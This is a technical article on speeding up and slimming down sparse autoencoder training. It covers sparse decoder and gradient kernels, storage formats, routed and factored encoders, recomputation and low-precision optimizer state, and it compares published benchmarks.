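The gradient for latent i on token t is the dot product of that token's row of G with the latent's decoder direction. A dense program computes this for all n latents, and the activation function then sets all but k of the results to zero. MatmulAtSparseIndices computes only the k results that are kept, using the table of latent numbers from the forward pass.

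The decoder gradient is harder to compute in parallel. The gradient for a latent's direction is a sum over tokens:

∂L/∂W_dec,i = Σₜ z_ti G_t

In the three-token example, TopK keeps latent 2 on both token A, with value 0.3, and token B, with value 2.1. The gradient of its decoder vector is therefore 0.3 G_A + 2.1 G_B. If two copies of a kernel process these tokens at the same time, both may read the stored gradient while it is still zero. Each then adds its own term and writes the result back, so the later write erases the term from the earlier one. The encoder gradient has the same problem. The decoder's forward pass avoids it because each copy of the kernel writes to its own block of the output.

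One remedy is atomic addition, in which the hardware reads, adds and writes in a single uninterruptible step, so additions to the same number happen one at a time. Their order can vary between runs, so differences in rounding may produce slightly different weights even with identical settings. Another remedy is to sort the active entries by latent, so that one copy of the kernel can add up the contributions from all the tokens for a latent and write the sum once.

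Most latents in the worked example rarely cause conflicts, since the average latent is active once every four batches. Conflicts come mostly from the very frequent latents. A latent active on 10% of tokens receives about 410 additions in every batch, all to the same 4,096 numbers.

The pre-bias gradient needs no special kernel, because summing D over the batch before multiplying, as described earlier, gives the same result:

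Σₜ (D_t W_enc) = (Σₜ D_t) W_enc

The rearrangement cuts the work from 2Bnd operations to 2nd, even if D is dense. In the worked example it still takes four times as many operations as a sparse product, because it goes through the whole dictionary. Skipping the latents that were inactive throughout the batch would remove at least three quarters of that work.

### The sixfold limit

The encoder's forward pass remains dense because it has to finish before the active latents are known. Adding up the table's last column and comparing it with six dense products gives

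speed-up = 12Bnd / (2Bnd + 8Bkd + 2nd) = 6 / (1 + 4k/n + 1/B)

The worked example comes to 5.997. A sparser SAE or a larger batch can only bring this closer to six, the limit Gao and colleagues also give. With 2,048 dead latents per token, AuxK's four sparse products add about 275 billion operations, less than 1% of the encoder's 35 trillion.

The limit depends on how many large products the dense program computes. SAEs that don't subtract b_pre before the encoder have only five, as do dense programs that already use the pre-bias rearrangement, so they can gain at most a factor of five. A trained SAE in use computes only the two forward products, so it can gain at most a factor of two.

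Sparse kernels also save memory. In the worked example, they replace the 16 GiB matrices for Z and D with tables of a few megabytes. The program still has to store the pre-activations, at least until selection finishes. Gao and colleagues found that the encoder's forward pass took much of the remaining compute and that the pre-activations took up much of the memory. The next section covers ways to reduce both.

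### Why measured gains differ from operation counts

A sparse product does little arithmetic for each number it reads, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. In the worked example, the sparse decoder reads 262,144 directions of 16 KiB each, or 4 GiB in total. This takes about 1.4 milliseconds on an accelerator that reads 3 terabytes a second, roughly the speed of an H100. The arithmetic would take only 0.005 milliseconds at 400 trillion operations a second. The dense decoder takes 88 milliseconds, so the sparse one is only about 60 times faster, even though it does 16,384 times less arithmetic.

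Computing the gradients moves even more data. The program has to clear two gradient arrays of 16 GiB before it adds anything to them, and the pre-bias calculation reads the whole encoder. At the same memory speed, all the sparse work in a step would take about 26 milliseconds. The next table combines this estimate with the earlier ones for the example.

| Part of the step | Dense program | Sparse program |
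|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | 88 ms | 88 ms |
| Other five computations | 440 ms | 26 ms |
| BatchTopK selection with PyTorch's standard routine | 130 ms | 130 ms |
| Total | 658 ms | 244 ms |

The step becomes roughly 2.7 times faster, or would be roughly 4.6 times faster if the selection took no time. These estimates leave out the optimizer, which takes equally long in both programs and would lower both speedups.

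Gains can also exceed the sixfold limit, because the limit counts only arithmetic. Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes. Their figure covers the whole system, including many fused kernels and how they split the SAE across accelerators. A fused kernel combines several operations, so it doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

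The developer alepot55 published timings in *Flash-SAE* that are close to the twofold limit for the forward pass alone. They were measured on a consumer GPU, using a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, d = 4,096 and k = 64, and processing 1,024 tokens at a time.

| Operation | PyTorch | Flash-SAE | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 22.9 ms | 21.7 ms | 1.06 |
| Decoder | 18.0 ms | 1.3 ms | 13.6 |
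| Full forward pass | 40.9 ms | 23.0 ms | 1.78 |

With Flash-SAE, the encoder takes 94% of the remaining time. Even a decoder that took no time would have raised the overall speed-up to only 1.88. Similarly, Flash-SAE reduces memory use by 97% for the decoder but by only 25% for the full pass.

Sparse kernels could reduce the number of operations by far more than sixfold when the decoder is much larger than the encoder. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads a language model's state at each layer and reconstructs the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, the transcoder needs 36 encoder matrices and 666 decoder matrices. Keeping only the encoder's forward pass dense would cut the number of operations by a factor of about 57.

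Part of the 2.9-fold speed-up measured on 128 GPUs came from dividing the decoder among the GPUs differently. With the new division but a dense decoder kernel, a step took 0.552 seconds. The best sparse kernel reduced this to 0.355 seconds, making the step 1.6 times faster. Most of the remaining time probably goes to moving data, since the model has about 94 billion weights.

Zhuo and colleagues also compared two sparse kernels. The gather kernel copies the active directions into a temporary array and adds them up with atomic operations. It took 0.436 seconds per step. In the worked example, its temporary array would take 4 GiB. The embedding_bag kernel was faster. It looks up, scales and sums the directions in a single pass, much like the pseudocode above.

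For small layers, TopK can be slower than a dense program. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) timed a two-matrix layer on one input at a time, using ordinary PyTorch functions. On the GPU, TopK was slower for all input sizes up to d = 1,024, and at d = 2,048 when the hidden layer was four times as wide, because selecting the latents took more time than the sparse product saved. The dictionaries that most need sparse kernels are far wider than these layers.

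### The flex-sae kernels

The research group T-Tech maintains flex-sae, a public set of kernels for training TopK SAEs. The kernels accompany HierarchicalTopK, the method described earlier that sums the reconstruction error over every sparsity level up to k. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) timed the kernels with 65,536 latents and d = 2,304. Times are in milliseconds per step.

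| Implementation | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, compiled PyTorch | 8.79 | 11.75 | 18.88 |
| TopK, OpenAI's kernels | 7.05 | 8.90 | 11.79 |
| TopK, kernels adapted from xFormers | 5.58 | 6.34 | 7.96 |
| HierarchicalTopK, compiled PyTorch | 12.82 | 23.38 | 43.85 |
| HierarchicalTopK, flex-sae's kernels | 6.70 | 7.99 | 10.61 |

xFormers is Meta's library of fast components for language models. The kernels adapted from it are 1.6 to 2.4 times faster than compiled PyTorch, with almost the same peak memory of about 2.9 GiB. The PyTorch version probably doesn't use a dense decoder, because its time more than doubles as k rises from 32 to 128, and the time of a dense product wouldn't depend on k. These gains therefore compare good sparse code with simple sparse code, and the gain over a dense decoder could be larger.

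HierarchicalTopK needs a special kernel more because a simple program stores a separate reconstruction for every sparsity level of every token, which raised peak memory to 19.8 GiB at k = 128. The flex-sae kernel keeps one running reconstruction, adding one latent at a time and updating the error after each addition, so peak memory stays at 2.93 GiB.

In the published timings, a HierarchicalTopK step takes 20% to 33% longer than one with the faster TopK kernels in the table, but is 5% to 10% faster than plain TopK with OpenAI's kernels. The first version of Balagansky and colleagues' paper estimated that the extra losses made a step only about 1% slower, but it timed batches of only 64 tokens. Steps took 9.92 milliseconds with their TopK kernel, 10.05 with HierarchicalTopK and 10.48 with OpenAI's kernels. The encoder's forward product for 64 tokens needs only about 19 billion operations,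 which is well under a millisecond of arithmetic on an H100. Most of the 10 milliseconds must have gone to other things, so a better decoder kernel could make little difference.

It isn't clear whether the times in the table include the encoder. T-Tech's *Flex SAE Kernels*, the model card for the release, describes them as times per training step but labels the rows as decoder backends. The kernels start from latents that the program has already selected, and they return the loss. According to the card, most of flex-sae has a permissive licence, but the TopK file includes code from Meta that is available only for non-commercial use.

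### Storing a varying number of latents

TopK's table has the same number of columns for every token. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and L1 SAEs need a format in which rows can differ in length, and the usual choice is compressed sparse row (CSR) storage. In the three-token example, BatchTopK keeps one latent for token A, three for B and two for C. CSR stores them as three lists:

| List | Contents |
|---|---|
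| Values | 0.9, 2.1, 1.6, 1.2, 1.8, 0.7 |
| Latents | 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5 |
| Offsets | 0, 1, 4, 6 |

The offsets mark where each token's entries begin. Counting positions from zero, token A has position 0, token B has positions 1 to 3 and token C has positions 4 and 5. The last offset is the total number of entries. The sparse decoder changes only slightly. Its inner loop runs from one offset to the next instead of from 1 to k. In the worked example the offsets take 16 KiB, so CSR needs little more memory than TopK's 2 MiB table and less than the 3 MiB list that gives a token number for every entry.

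Building these lists from a matrix of activations takes several steps:

1. One kernel counts the nonzero activations of each token.
2. A running total of the counts gives the offsets.
3. The CPU reads the final total and reserves exactly enough memory.
4. Another kernel goes through the activations again and writes the values and latent numbers.

The third step causes a delay because the CPU can't reserve the memory until the GPU has finished counting. Normally the CPU queues kernels well ahead, so the GPU always has work. Here the GPU runs out of work and sits idle until the CPU queues more. BatchTopK avoids the delay in training because the total is always k × B. The total isn't known in advance for JumpReLU and L1 SAEs, or for a BatchTopK SAE that has been converted to a fixed threshold.

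The alternative is to reserve a fixed number of slots per token, for example 512. The program can then skip the first count and the wait. In the worked example this takes 16 MiB, which is eight times the size of TopK's table but a thousandth the size of the dense matrix.

A fixed buffer can overflow, however. If 600 latents are active on a token, 88 of them don't fit, and the program may continue without an error message. TopK would drop the weakest latents, but in kernels written for JumpReLU SAEs in 2026, parallel blocks fill slots in whatever order they reach them, so the missing latents can include the strongest. With the safety check off, the published decoder loop also runs to the full count of 600, so it would then read the next token's slots. The check stops the program if the largest count exceeds the buffer size, but the CPU again has to wait for the GPU to report that count.

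Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* describes a hybrid storage scheme, developed with Nvidia, for the MLP blocks of language models. It stores the activations of about 99% of tokens in a compact sparse format and puts the few tokens with too many active neurons in a dense backup matrix. No activations are dropped, and the program doesn't have to reserve more slots for every token to fit an unusual one. Models in which over 95% of the MLP neurons are inactive on any given token ran more than 20% faster. An SAE has far fewer active units and should gain more from the same idea, though Sakana AI didn't test one.

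### Benchmarks for JumpReLU decoders

The 2026 JumpReLU kernels are written in Triton, a Python-based language for writing GPU kernels. Their developer timed them on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. The main test used 65,536 latents, d = 768 and 32 tokens at a time. The following speeds are for the decoder kernel alone and exclude the time taken to build the sparse lists.

| Active latents per token | Speed compared with a dense decoder |
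|---|---|
| 16 | 25.5× |
| 64 | 12.8× |
| 256 | 5.0× |
| 1,024 | 1.7× |
| 4,096 | 0.6× |

With 64 active latents, the kernel does 1,024 times less arithmetic than a dense decoder but is only 12.8 times faster. It becomes slower than a dense decoder at between 1,024 and 4,096 active latents, or 1.6% to 6.3% of the dictionary. With 64 active latents, the speedup grows from 1.5 times for a dictionary of 4,096 latents to 22.5 times for one of 131,072.

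Building the lists removes much of this advantage. The next table includes that step, again with 64 active latents.

| Method | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Dense product | 288 µs | 1.0 |
| PyTorch's own sparse functions | 210 µs | 1.4 |
| Exact allocation | 151 µs | 1.9 |
| Fixed allocation with overflow check | 115 µs | 2.5 |
| Fixed allocation without check | 41 µs | 7.0 |

The decoder kernel takes about 23 microseconds, and building the fixed-size lists takes another 18. The overflow check adds 74 microseconds, although it only reads one number back to the CPU. This delay would hardly matter in a training step that takes hundreds of milliseconds. With 256 tokens instead of 32, the version without the check was only 3.1 times faster than the dense product, so these speed-ups can't be assumed to hold for training batches with thousands of tokens.

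The developer also reports "end-to-end" results for five published SAEs. With the overflow check, the speed-up ranges from 2.5 times for a Qwen SAE with 32,768 latents to 14.5 times for a Gemma Scope SAE with 262,144. Without the check, the Gemma Scope speed-up is 22.6 times.

These can't be speed-ups of a full forward pass. The encoder stays dense, and its matrix product is as large as the decoder's. If the two take equally long and the decoder becomes s times faster, the whole pass speeds up by

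2 / (1 + 1/s)

A 14.5x decoder speed-up makes the full pass 1.87x faster, and a 2.5x decoder speed-up makes it 1.43x faster. The benchmark replaced only the decoder's matrix product in an existing JumpReLU implementation, so the reported times almost certainly cover only that step. They are useful as decoder timings on real SAEs, and they suggest a full-pass speed-up close to the 1.78x in the Flash-SAE results.

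These kernels handle only the forward pass. Training a JumpReLU SAE would also require sparse gradients and a second list of the latents close to their thresholds. MatmulAtSparseIndices is well suited to the threshold gradient, which needs one dot product between a decoder direction and the reconstruction error for each entry on the second list.

### When L1-trained SAEs can use sparse kernels

In principle, an SAE with an L1 penalty can use all the same operations. An inactive latent gets no gradient from the ReLU or the penalty, so D is zero wherever Z is zero, as with TopK. By the end of training, the activations can easily be sparse enough. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet averaged fewer than 300 active latents, which is below 0.03% of the smallest of the three dictionaries.

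Early in training, though, about 500,000 latents are active on each token in the worked example. Storing them as a list, with four bytes for each latent's index and four for its value, then takes as much memory as the dense matrix (16 GiB), and a sparse kernel would be much slower than a dense one. A buffer with 512 slots per token would drop 99.9% of the active latents.

The solution is to start with dense kernels and switch to sparse ones later. According to Zhuo and colleagues, programs for training JumpReLU transcoders already do this by monitoring L0 and switching when it falls below a crossover point. The same method would work for an L1 SAE. If L0 falls quickly, the dense steps needn't add much time. For example, if sparse steps are four times as fast as dense ones and the first 5% of steps have to be dense, the run takes 15% longer than a fully sparse one.

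TopK doesn't need the switch even when k changes during training, because the size of the table is still known at every step. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, lower the number of active latents per token from 3,600 to 360 over the first quarter of training.

Penalties on inactive latents can make D dense again, whatever the activation function. Anthropic's pre-act loss is one example, if it uses the pre-activation uᵢ as its name suggests. It would then give latent i a gradient of −λ_P‖W_dec,i‖ on every token where the latent is below its threshold, which is nearly every token. Computing the encoder gradient densely for this reason would leave two dense products instead of one and lower the sixfold limit to threefold.

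This penalty can be handled efficiently because its gradient for a given latent is the same on every inactive token. The program can sum x − b_pre over the whole batch once and then, for each latent, subtract the terms for the tokens on which that latent was active, which requires only the sparse list. Multiplying the result by −λ_P‖W_dec,i‖ gives the penalty's contribution to the encoder gradient.

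## Reducing the encoder, memory and optimizer costs that remain

Sparse kernels don't reduce the encoder's computation, the memory its pre-activations need or the optimizer's work. The encoder takes a dot product with every latent for every token, which accounts for 88 of the sparse step's 244 milliseconds in the worked example. The pre-activations fill 16 GiB. The optimizer, which that estimate left out, updates every parameter in every step, including those of idle latents, because their running averages are rarely exactly zero. For each parameter, Adam reads the weight, the gradient and two running averages, then writes back everything except the gradient. These seven reads and writes, each covering a 32 GiB array, take about 80 milliseconds at 3 terabytes a second, almost as long as the encoder takes.

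### Routing each token to a small SAE

Mudide and colleagues designed the Switch SAE to reduce the encoder's arithmetic and the pre-activations together. It borrows from mixture-of-experts language models, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, the experts. In a Switch SAE, each expert is a small TopK SAE with its own latents:

1. The router multiplies the activation vector by a small matrix and turns the results into N probabilities that add up to one, one for each expert.
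2. The program picks the expert with the highest probability, p.
3. That expert encodes the token, keeps its k largest pre-activations and decodes them.
4. The program multiplies the expert's output by p and adds b_pre.

Picking an expert has no gradient, but the multiplication by p does, and this is how the router learns. Left alone, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. The training loss therefore includes a balancing term:

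α · N · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. The term equals α when tokens and probabilities are spread evenly, and Nα when they all go to one expert.

With 64 experts of 16,384 latents each, the worked example's encoder does 64 times less arithmetic. The pre-activations shrink from 16 GiB to 256 MiB, but the weights, gradients and optimizer state stay the same size. Each expert gets only about 64 of the 4,096 tokens in a batch, but the accelerator still has to read all 16 GiB of encoder weights. That takes about 5.7 milliseconds, so the encoder becomes at most about 15 times faster.

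All of a token's active latents must belong to the same expert, so in this example 98% of pairs of latents can never be active together. A latent for England would be useful for a headline about Wimbledon and for one about a British election. If the router sends the two headlines to different experts, each expert needs its own copy of the latent.

Because of these copies, how Switch SAEs compare with other designs depends on whether training compute or dictionary width is held equal. Mudide and colleagues found that at equal training compute, Switch SAEs had a substantially better tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity than other designs. At equal width, and so with almost the same number of parameters, they reconstructed somewhat worse than TopK and needed extra latents to match it. Equal compute allows many extra latents, since every expert can be as wide as the whole TopK SAE. In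 the worked example, 64 such experts would have 67 million latents, and their weights alone would take 2 TiB.

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result at equal compute. On GPT-2 small, a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents in 32 experts failed to beat a TopK SAE with 768. The paper attributes this to duplicated features. But a Switch SAE whose experts were all copies of the TopK SAE would match it, so the failure must come from how the experts were trained, not from what they could represent. The baseline is also unusual because its dictionary is no wider than GPT-2 small's activation vector and, at the highest reported L0, a sixth of its latents are active on every token. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about dictionaries with millions of latents.

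Scale SAE activates several smaller experts per token and selects the top k latents across all of them. It activates 2 of 64 experts, 4 of 128 or 8 of 256, so the encoder always computes 768 pre-activations. It also learns a factor that enlarges each encoder direction's deviation from its expert's average direction, which makes the latents within an expert differ more from one another. In the paper that introduced it, Scale SAE's reconstruction error was 37% to 43% below that of the next best design at L0 values of 32, 64 and 128. Most of the benefit came from activating two experts instead of one.

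### Routes that already exist

A mixture-of-experts language model already has a trained router, and *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) reuses it to choose which SAE latents to score for each token. Each of the 128 experts in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has its own dictionary of 512 latents, for a total of 65,536. The model sends each token to eight experts, so the SAE scores only those experts' 4,096 latents and keeps up to four from each dictionary. It reconstructs the experts' outputs rather than the residual stream.

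After 10 million tokens, this SAE explained 51.8% of the variance. A control with the same number of latents scored all 65,536 and reached 48.1%. The control assigned dictionaries by an expert's rank among the router's choices, not by which expert it was. When Bistras and Johnson randomly reassigned the SAE's dictionaries to experts for each text, explained variance fell to 38.7%, so a stable link between expert and dictionary matters. Part of the advantage may be geometric, because each expert writes to at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions and knowing the expert narrows down where its output can lie.

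The routed SAE took 10% to 12% more accelerator time to train than the wide control, although it scored only one sixteenth as many latents. Bistras and Johnson suspect that training was slowed by distributing tokens, running many small matrix products and using an optimizer that still updates every parameter, but they didn't finish profiling the run. Until someone writes better kernels for routed SAEs, operation counts will be a poor way to estimate how long they take to train.

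The SAE's own latents can also act as the router. In Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, every latent of an ordinary TopK SAE is the parent of a small SAE that runs only when the parent is active. The parent might stand for dogs and its sub-latents for breeds. The small SAE first projects the activation vector down to a few dimensions, then picks a single sub-latent, and projects the result back up. With k parents, m_top parents in total and s dimensions in each small SAE, the forward pass takes roughly

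m_top·d + 2ksd

multiplications, plus much smaller terms. The first part dominates, so the sub-latents add little to the cost of the parents.

On Gemma 2 2B, this hierarchical SAE explained more variance than ordinary TopK SAEs and disturbed the model's predictions less, at several dictionary sizes. But it can use up to 2k directions per token, because each active parent adds its own direction and that of one sub-latent. Its restriction differs from the Switch SAE's. A sub-latent can be active only when its parent is, and each parent can have only one active sub-latent, so if "corgi" and "greyhound" share a parent, a token that refers to both can activate only one of them.

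### Product-key encoders

A product-key encoder replaces the large encoder matrix with two small ones. Suppose each has 1,024 directions, whose dot products with the input give scores a₁ to a₁₀₂₄ and b₁ to b₁₀₂₄. Every pair (i, j) is a latent with pre-activation aᵢ + bⱼ and its own decoder direction. The 2,048 encoder directions thus index 1,048,576 latents, enough for the worked example.

The program doesn't need to compute a million sums. It runs TopK three times:

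1. It finds the k largest a scores.
2. It finds the k largest b scores.
3. It adds each of the first to each of the second and keeps the k largest of the k² sums.

Suppose k = 2, the scores for a are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the scores for b are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The program keeps 0.9 and 0.5 from the first list and 0.8 and 0.3 from the second. The four sums are 1.7, 1.2, 1.3 and 0.8. The two largest are 1.7 and 1.3, so latents (1, 1) and (2, 1) are active.

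The answer is exact. If aᵢ isn't among the k largest a scores, at least k others are as large, and adding the same bⱼ to each of them gives k sums at least as large as aᵢ + bⱼ. The same argument can reduce the number of sums to check in the last step. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026), which uses product keys to select memory slots in a language model, sorts both lists first. For example, the sum of the third largest a and the fifth largest b has at least 14 others that equal or exceed it, so it needs checking only if k is at least 15. For k = 64, this leaves 280 of the 4,096 sums to check.

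The saving has a price, because the sums aren't independent:

u₁₁ + u₂₂ = u₁₂ + u₂₁

where uᵢⱼ is the pre-activation of latent (i, j). If latents (1, 1) and (2, 2) are both in the top k, then (1, 2) and (2, 1) can't both fall below the cut-off, since their sum would be too small. Apart from ties, at least one of them has to be active too, whether or not its concept is present. This applies to any two latents that differ in both indices, which is almost every pair in the dictionary.

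EleutherAI tested product keys on skip transcoders for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. A skip transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input and includes a linear shortcut from input to output. The product-key transcoders had 32 to 512 times as many latents as input dimensions, compared with 16 to 128 times for ordinary TopK transcoders. With the same number of latents, the product-key transcoders trained faster, but they needed more latents to reach the same error. The extra latents were worthwhile up to a point, because the product-key transcoders could have up to four times as many latents as the TopK ones and still train faster.

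At the largest expansion, 512 times, transcoders with product keys took longer to train than ordinary transcoders that had a lower error. This was partly because the largest versions fit in the memory of EleutherAI's GPU only with a batch size of 2 instead of 32. The advantage at smaller sizes wasn't consistent across the three layers tested, and the training curves suggested that longer runs wouldn't close the remaining gap. The latents were slightly easier to explain than those of ordinary transcoders, but EleutherAI was still unsure whether product keys were worth using.

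### Kronecker-factored encoders

KronSAE, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, loosens this restriction by using many small groups, called heads. Each head has two short lists of encoder directions, and every pair across the two lists is a latent. If a token's dot products with the two directions are u and v, the latent's value before selection is

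√(uv) if u > 0 and v > 0, and 0 otherwise

A latent can therefore be active only if both of its parent directions respond. Kurochkin and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 2B, in which one direction responds to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. Pairing it with a direction for regions gives a latent for geographical divisions, while pairing it with another direction gives a latent for spirituality and consciousness.

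The product-key restriction applies again in multiplicative form, because the values of latents (1, 1) and (2, 2) have the same product as those of (1, 2) and (2, 1). It holds only within a head, so latents in different heads can combine freely.

A head with lists of a and b directions needs a + b dot products to compute ab latents. Two lists of four need 8 dot products for 16 latents, half as many as an ordinary encoder, and longer lists save more. On Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, Kurochkin and colleagues cut the encoder's operations by more than 40% and lost less than 1% of explained variance. At two of the three layers, the closest match to TopK came from heads in which one list had a single direction. Such a head saves no compute, because it needs b + 1 dot products for b latents, slightly more than an ordinary encoder.

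KronSAE also had less feature absorption than TopK. It works less well with JumpReLU than with TopK. At an L0 of 32, replacing the ordinary encoder with the factored one lowered explained variance from 81.3% to 79.0% with JumpReLU, but raised it slightly with TopK, from 80.9% to 81.4%.

The next table shows results for all these encoders on the worked example. The hierarchical SAE has 16,384 parents, 32 of them active, with 64 sub-latents per parent and 16 dimensions per small SAE. KronSAE has 4,096 heads, each with a list of 8 and a list of 32.

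| Encoder | Full-length dot products per token | Encoder weights | Values to select from per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,048,576 | 4.3 billion | 1,048,576 |
| Switch, 64 experts | 16,448 | 4.3 billion | 16,384 |
| Hierarchical | 16,896 | 1.2 billion | 18,432 |
| Product-key | 2,048 | 8.4 million | 2,048 scores, then 4,096 sums |
| KronSAE | 163,840 | 671 million | 1,048,576 |

KronSAE reduces the arithmetic, but it still forms every latent's value before selecting, so the table of values is no smaller. The Switch SAE shrinks that table but doesn't reduce the number of weights. Product keys nearly eliminate the encoder's half of the parameters, but restrict which latents can be active together far more than KronSAE does.

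### Avoiding the full table of pre-activations

An SAE with an ordinary encoder can still avoid storing all its pre-activations at once, most simply by splitting the batch. EleutherAI's training library, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, shows how to feed each batch to the encoder in two halves and add up the gradients. In the worked example, this would halve the pre-activation table to 8 GiB. Splitting doesn't change the result for TopK, because each token's selection is independent. BatchTopK would select from each half separately, which changes the number of latents that individual tokens get.

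Splitting the dictionary avoids this problem. The program handles one block of latents at a time:

1. It computes the pre-activations of all tokens for the first 65,536 latents, which take 1 GiB in the worked example.
2. It copies the k × B largest values to a list.
3. It computes the next block in the same memory, and updates the list with any values that are large enough.

After 16 blocks, the list holds exactly the entries that BatchTopK would select from the full table. A dense program needs the pre-activations again to compute gradients, so it recomputes each block during the backward pass. Recomputing block by block saves a lot of memory in an SAE, unlike recomputing layer by layer.

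*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a 2026 study by chanind-goodfire for the interpretability company Goodfire, measured the effect. The study trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B using an Nvidia H100 and blocks of 65,536 latents.

| Latents | Memory, full table | Memory, recomputed | Time per step, full table | Time per step, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 524,288 | 44.6 GiB | 22.9 GiB | 0.255 s | 0.354 s |
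| 786,432 | 66.8 GiB | 34.2 GiB | 0.384 s | 0.505 s |

Recomputation halved the memory and made each step 31% to 39% slower. Sparse kernels should avoid most of this slowdown, because their gradients need only the selected entries, which are already in the list.

A fused kernel avoids writing even one block of pre-activations to main memory. It computes a small tile at a time in fast on-chip memory, keeps the largest few values and discards the rest. Automatic tools don't yet do this well. *Sparton* (2026) describes the same problem in text retrieval, where a model scores every word in a vocabulary at every position and keeps only each word's highest score. PyTorch treats the matrix product as an indivisible operation and stores its whole output for the backward pass, even if the next operation discards nearly all of it. Neither compiling the code nor splitting it into tiles was enough, so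 *Sparton* uses a hand-written kernel that stores only the maxima and computes gradients only at those positions.

Fusion helps most when selection is slow. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) searched a million vectors of 128 dimensions for the 1,024 best matches to each of 1,024 queries, using a Google TPU. The matrix product took 7 milliseconds and exact selection took 587. Its two-stage method keeps a few top candidates from each of many small groups, then selects from those. With the first stage fused into the matrix product, the whole search took 10 milliseconds and found 99% of the correct matches. The matrix product also became slightly faster because the program no longer had to write out its result.

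An SAE would gain less from avoiding the write, because its encoder has 4,096 input dimensions instead of 128 and does 32 times as much arithmetic for each value it produces. In the worked example, writing 16 GiB takes about 6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 88. Removing most of the estimated 130 milliseconds spent on selection would save much more time.

Flash-SAE, by alepot55, fuses the encoder with TopK so that it returns only the selected indices and values. This saved 20% of the encoder's memory but hardly any time. The memory saving is about what one would expect, because the pre-activation table is B/d times as large as the encoder's weight matrix. In that benchmark B/d is one quarter, so the table makes up a fifth of their combined size. In the worked example B and d are equal, so fusion could save half.

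JumpReLU should be easier to fuse than TopK because it requires no ranking across tiles, but its kernel must have space for a varying number of results.

At small batch sizes, the table of pre-activations takes up little memory. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* reports that, with a batch of 64 tokens and 65,536 latents, fusing the loss into the decoder left peak memory unchanged at about 6.4 GB. At four bytes per number, the pre-activations would take only 17 MB, while the weights, gradients and Adam's averages would take 4.8 GB.

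### Storing weights and optimizer state in fewer bits

The remaining way to save memory is to use fewer bits for each number. Goodfire's study compared eleven combinations of precision for the weights, the matrix products and Adam's two averages (the optimizer state). Its SAEs mostly used BatchTopK with k = 100 and 32,768 latents. They were trained on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B or Qwen2.5-3B, using 500 million tokens.

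It evaluated them by sparse probing on 113 text-classification tasks and by reconstruction error on tokens left out of training because their activations are unusually large, mainly the first token of each text. On Gemma 2 2B, the activation vector at this position is about 14 times as long as usual. The table gives the error on these tokens relative to the error after training in full 32-bit precision.

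| Weights and matrix products | Optimizer state | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.00 |
| 16-bit weights | 32-bit | 0.99 |
| 8-bit matrix products, three versions | 16-bit or wider | 0.98 to 1.05 |
| 16-bit weights | 16-bit | 1.22 |
| 16-bit weights | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.10 |
| 16-bit weights | 8-bit integers | 23.5 |
| 16-bit weights | 4-bit integers | 24.4 |
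| 8-bit matrix products | 8-bit integers | 30.9 |
| 16-bit weights | 8-bit floating point | 65.7 |

The precision of the weights and matrix products makes almost no difference, but an optimizer state of 8 bits or fewer makes the error on these tokens at least 23 times as large unless the optimizer uses stochastic rounding, explained below. Each row with a state of 16 bits or more comes from a single run, except the full-precision baseline.

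The damage from an 8-bit state barely shows up in probing scores, which fell by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These drops are smaller than the variation between full-precision runs that differed only in their random seed, which was 0.0056 on Gemma and 0.0040 on Qwen. A test of whether researchers can change specific facts by editing latents also showed no harm. Only the 4-bit state clearly lowered probing scores on both models. These benchmarks average over ordinary tokens, and tokens with very large activations make up a fraction of a percent of the text.

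The tokens' absence from training doesn't explain the failure, because every recipe came within 24% of full precision on another excluded group, whose activations were smaller than usual. But activation size doesn't predict how bad the failure is. Qwen's first tokens have even larger activations, about 55 times the usual length, yet the 8-bit state increased their error only 5.6 times. Every text starts with such a token, though researchers who never apply their SAEs to these tokens may not mind the failure.

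Stochastic rounding repairs most of the damage. Adam's averages change very slowly, and when a parameter's gradient is zero, v should fall by only 0.1% in a step. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, and neighbouring ones are usually further apart than that, so ordinary rounding returns the old value and v never changes. Stochastic rounding instead picks one of the two nearest values at random, with the nearer one more likely. If the exact result lies a tenth of the way from one value to the next, it rounds to the next value one time in ten. Each step is noisy, but the rounding is correct on average. On the affected groups of tokens, this brought the error back to within 2.2 times that of full precision. At a million latents, it made each step 1.6% slower and used no extra memory.

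### When rounding changes JumpReLU's sparsity

Low precision can do more harm to an SAE with learned thresholds. The study also included JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's tanh recipe, with λ set for a target L0 of 100. Identical settings led to very different sparsity:

| Optimizer state | L0 |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 17.3 |
| 8-bit | 69.8 |
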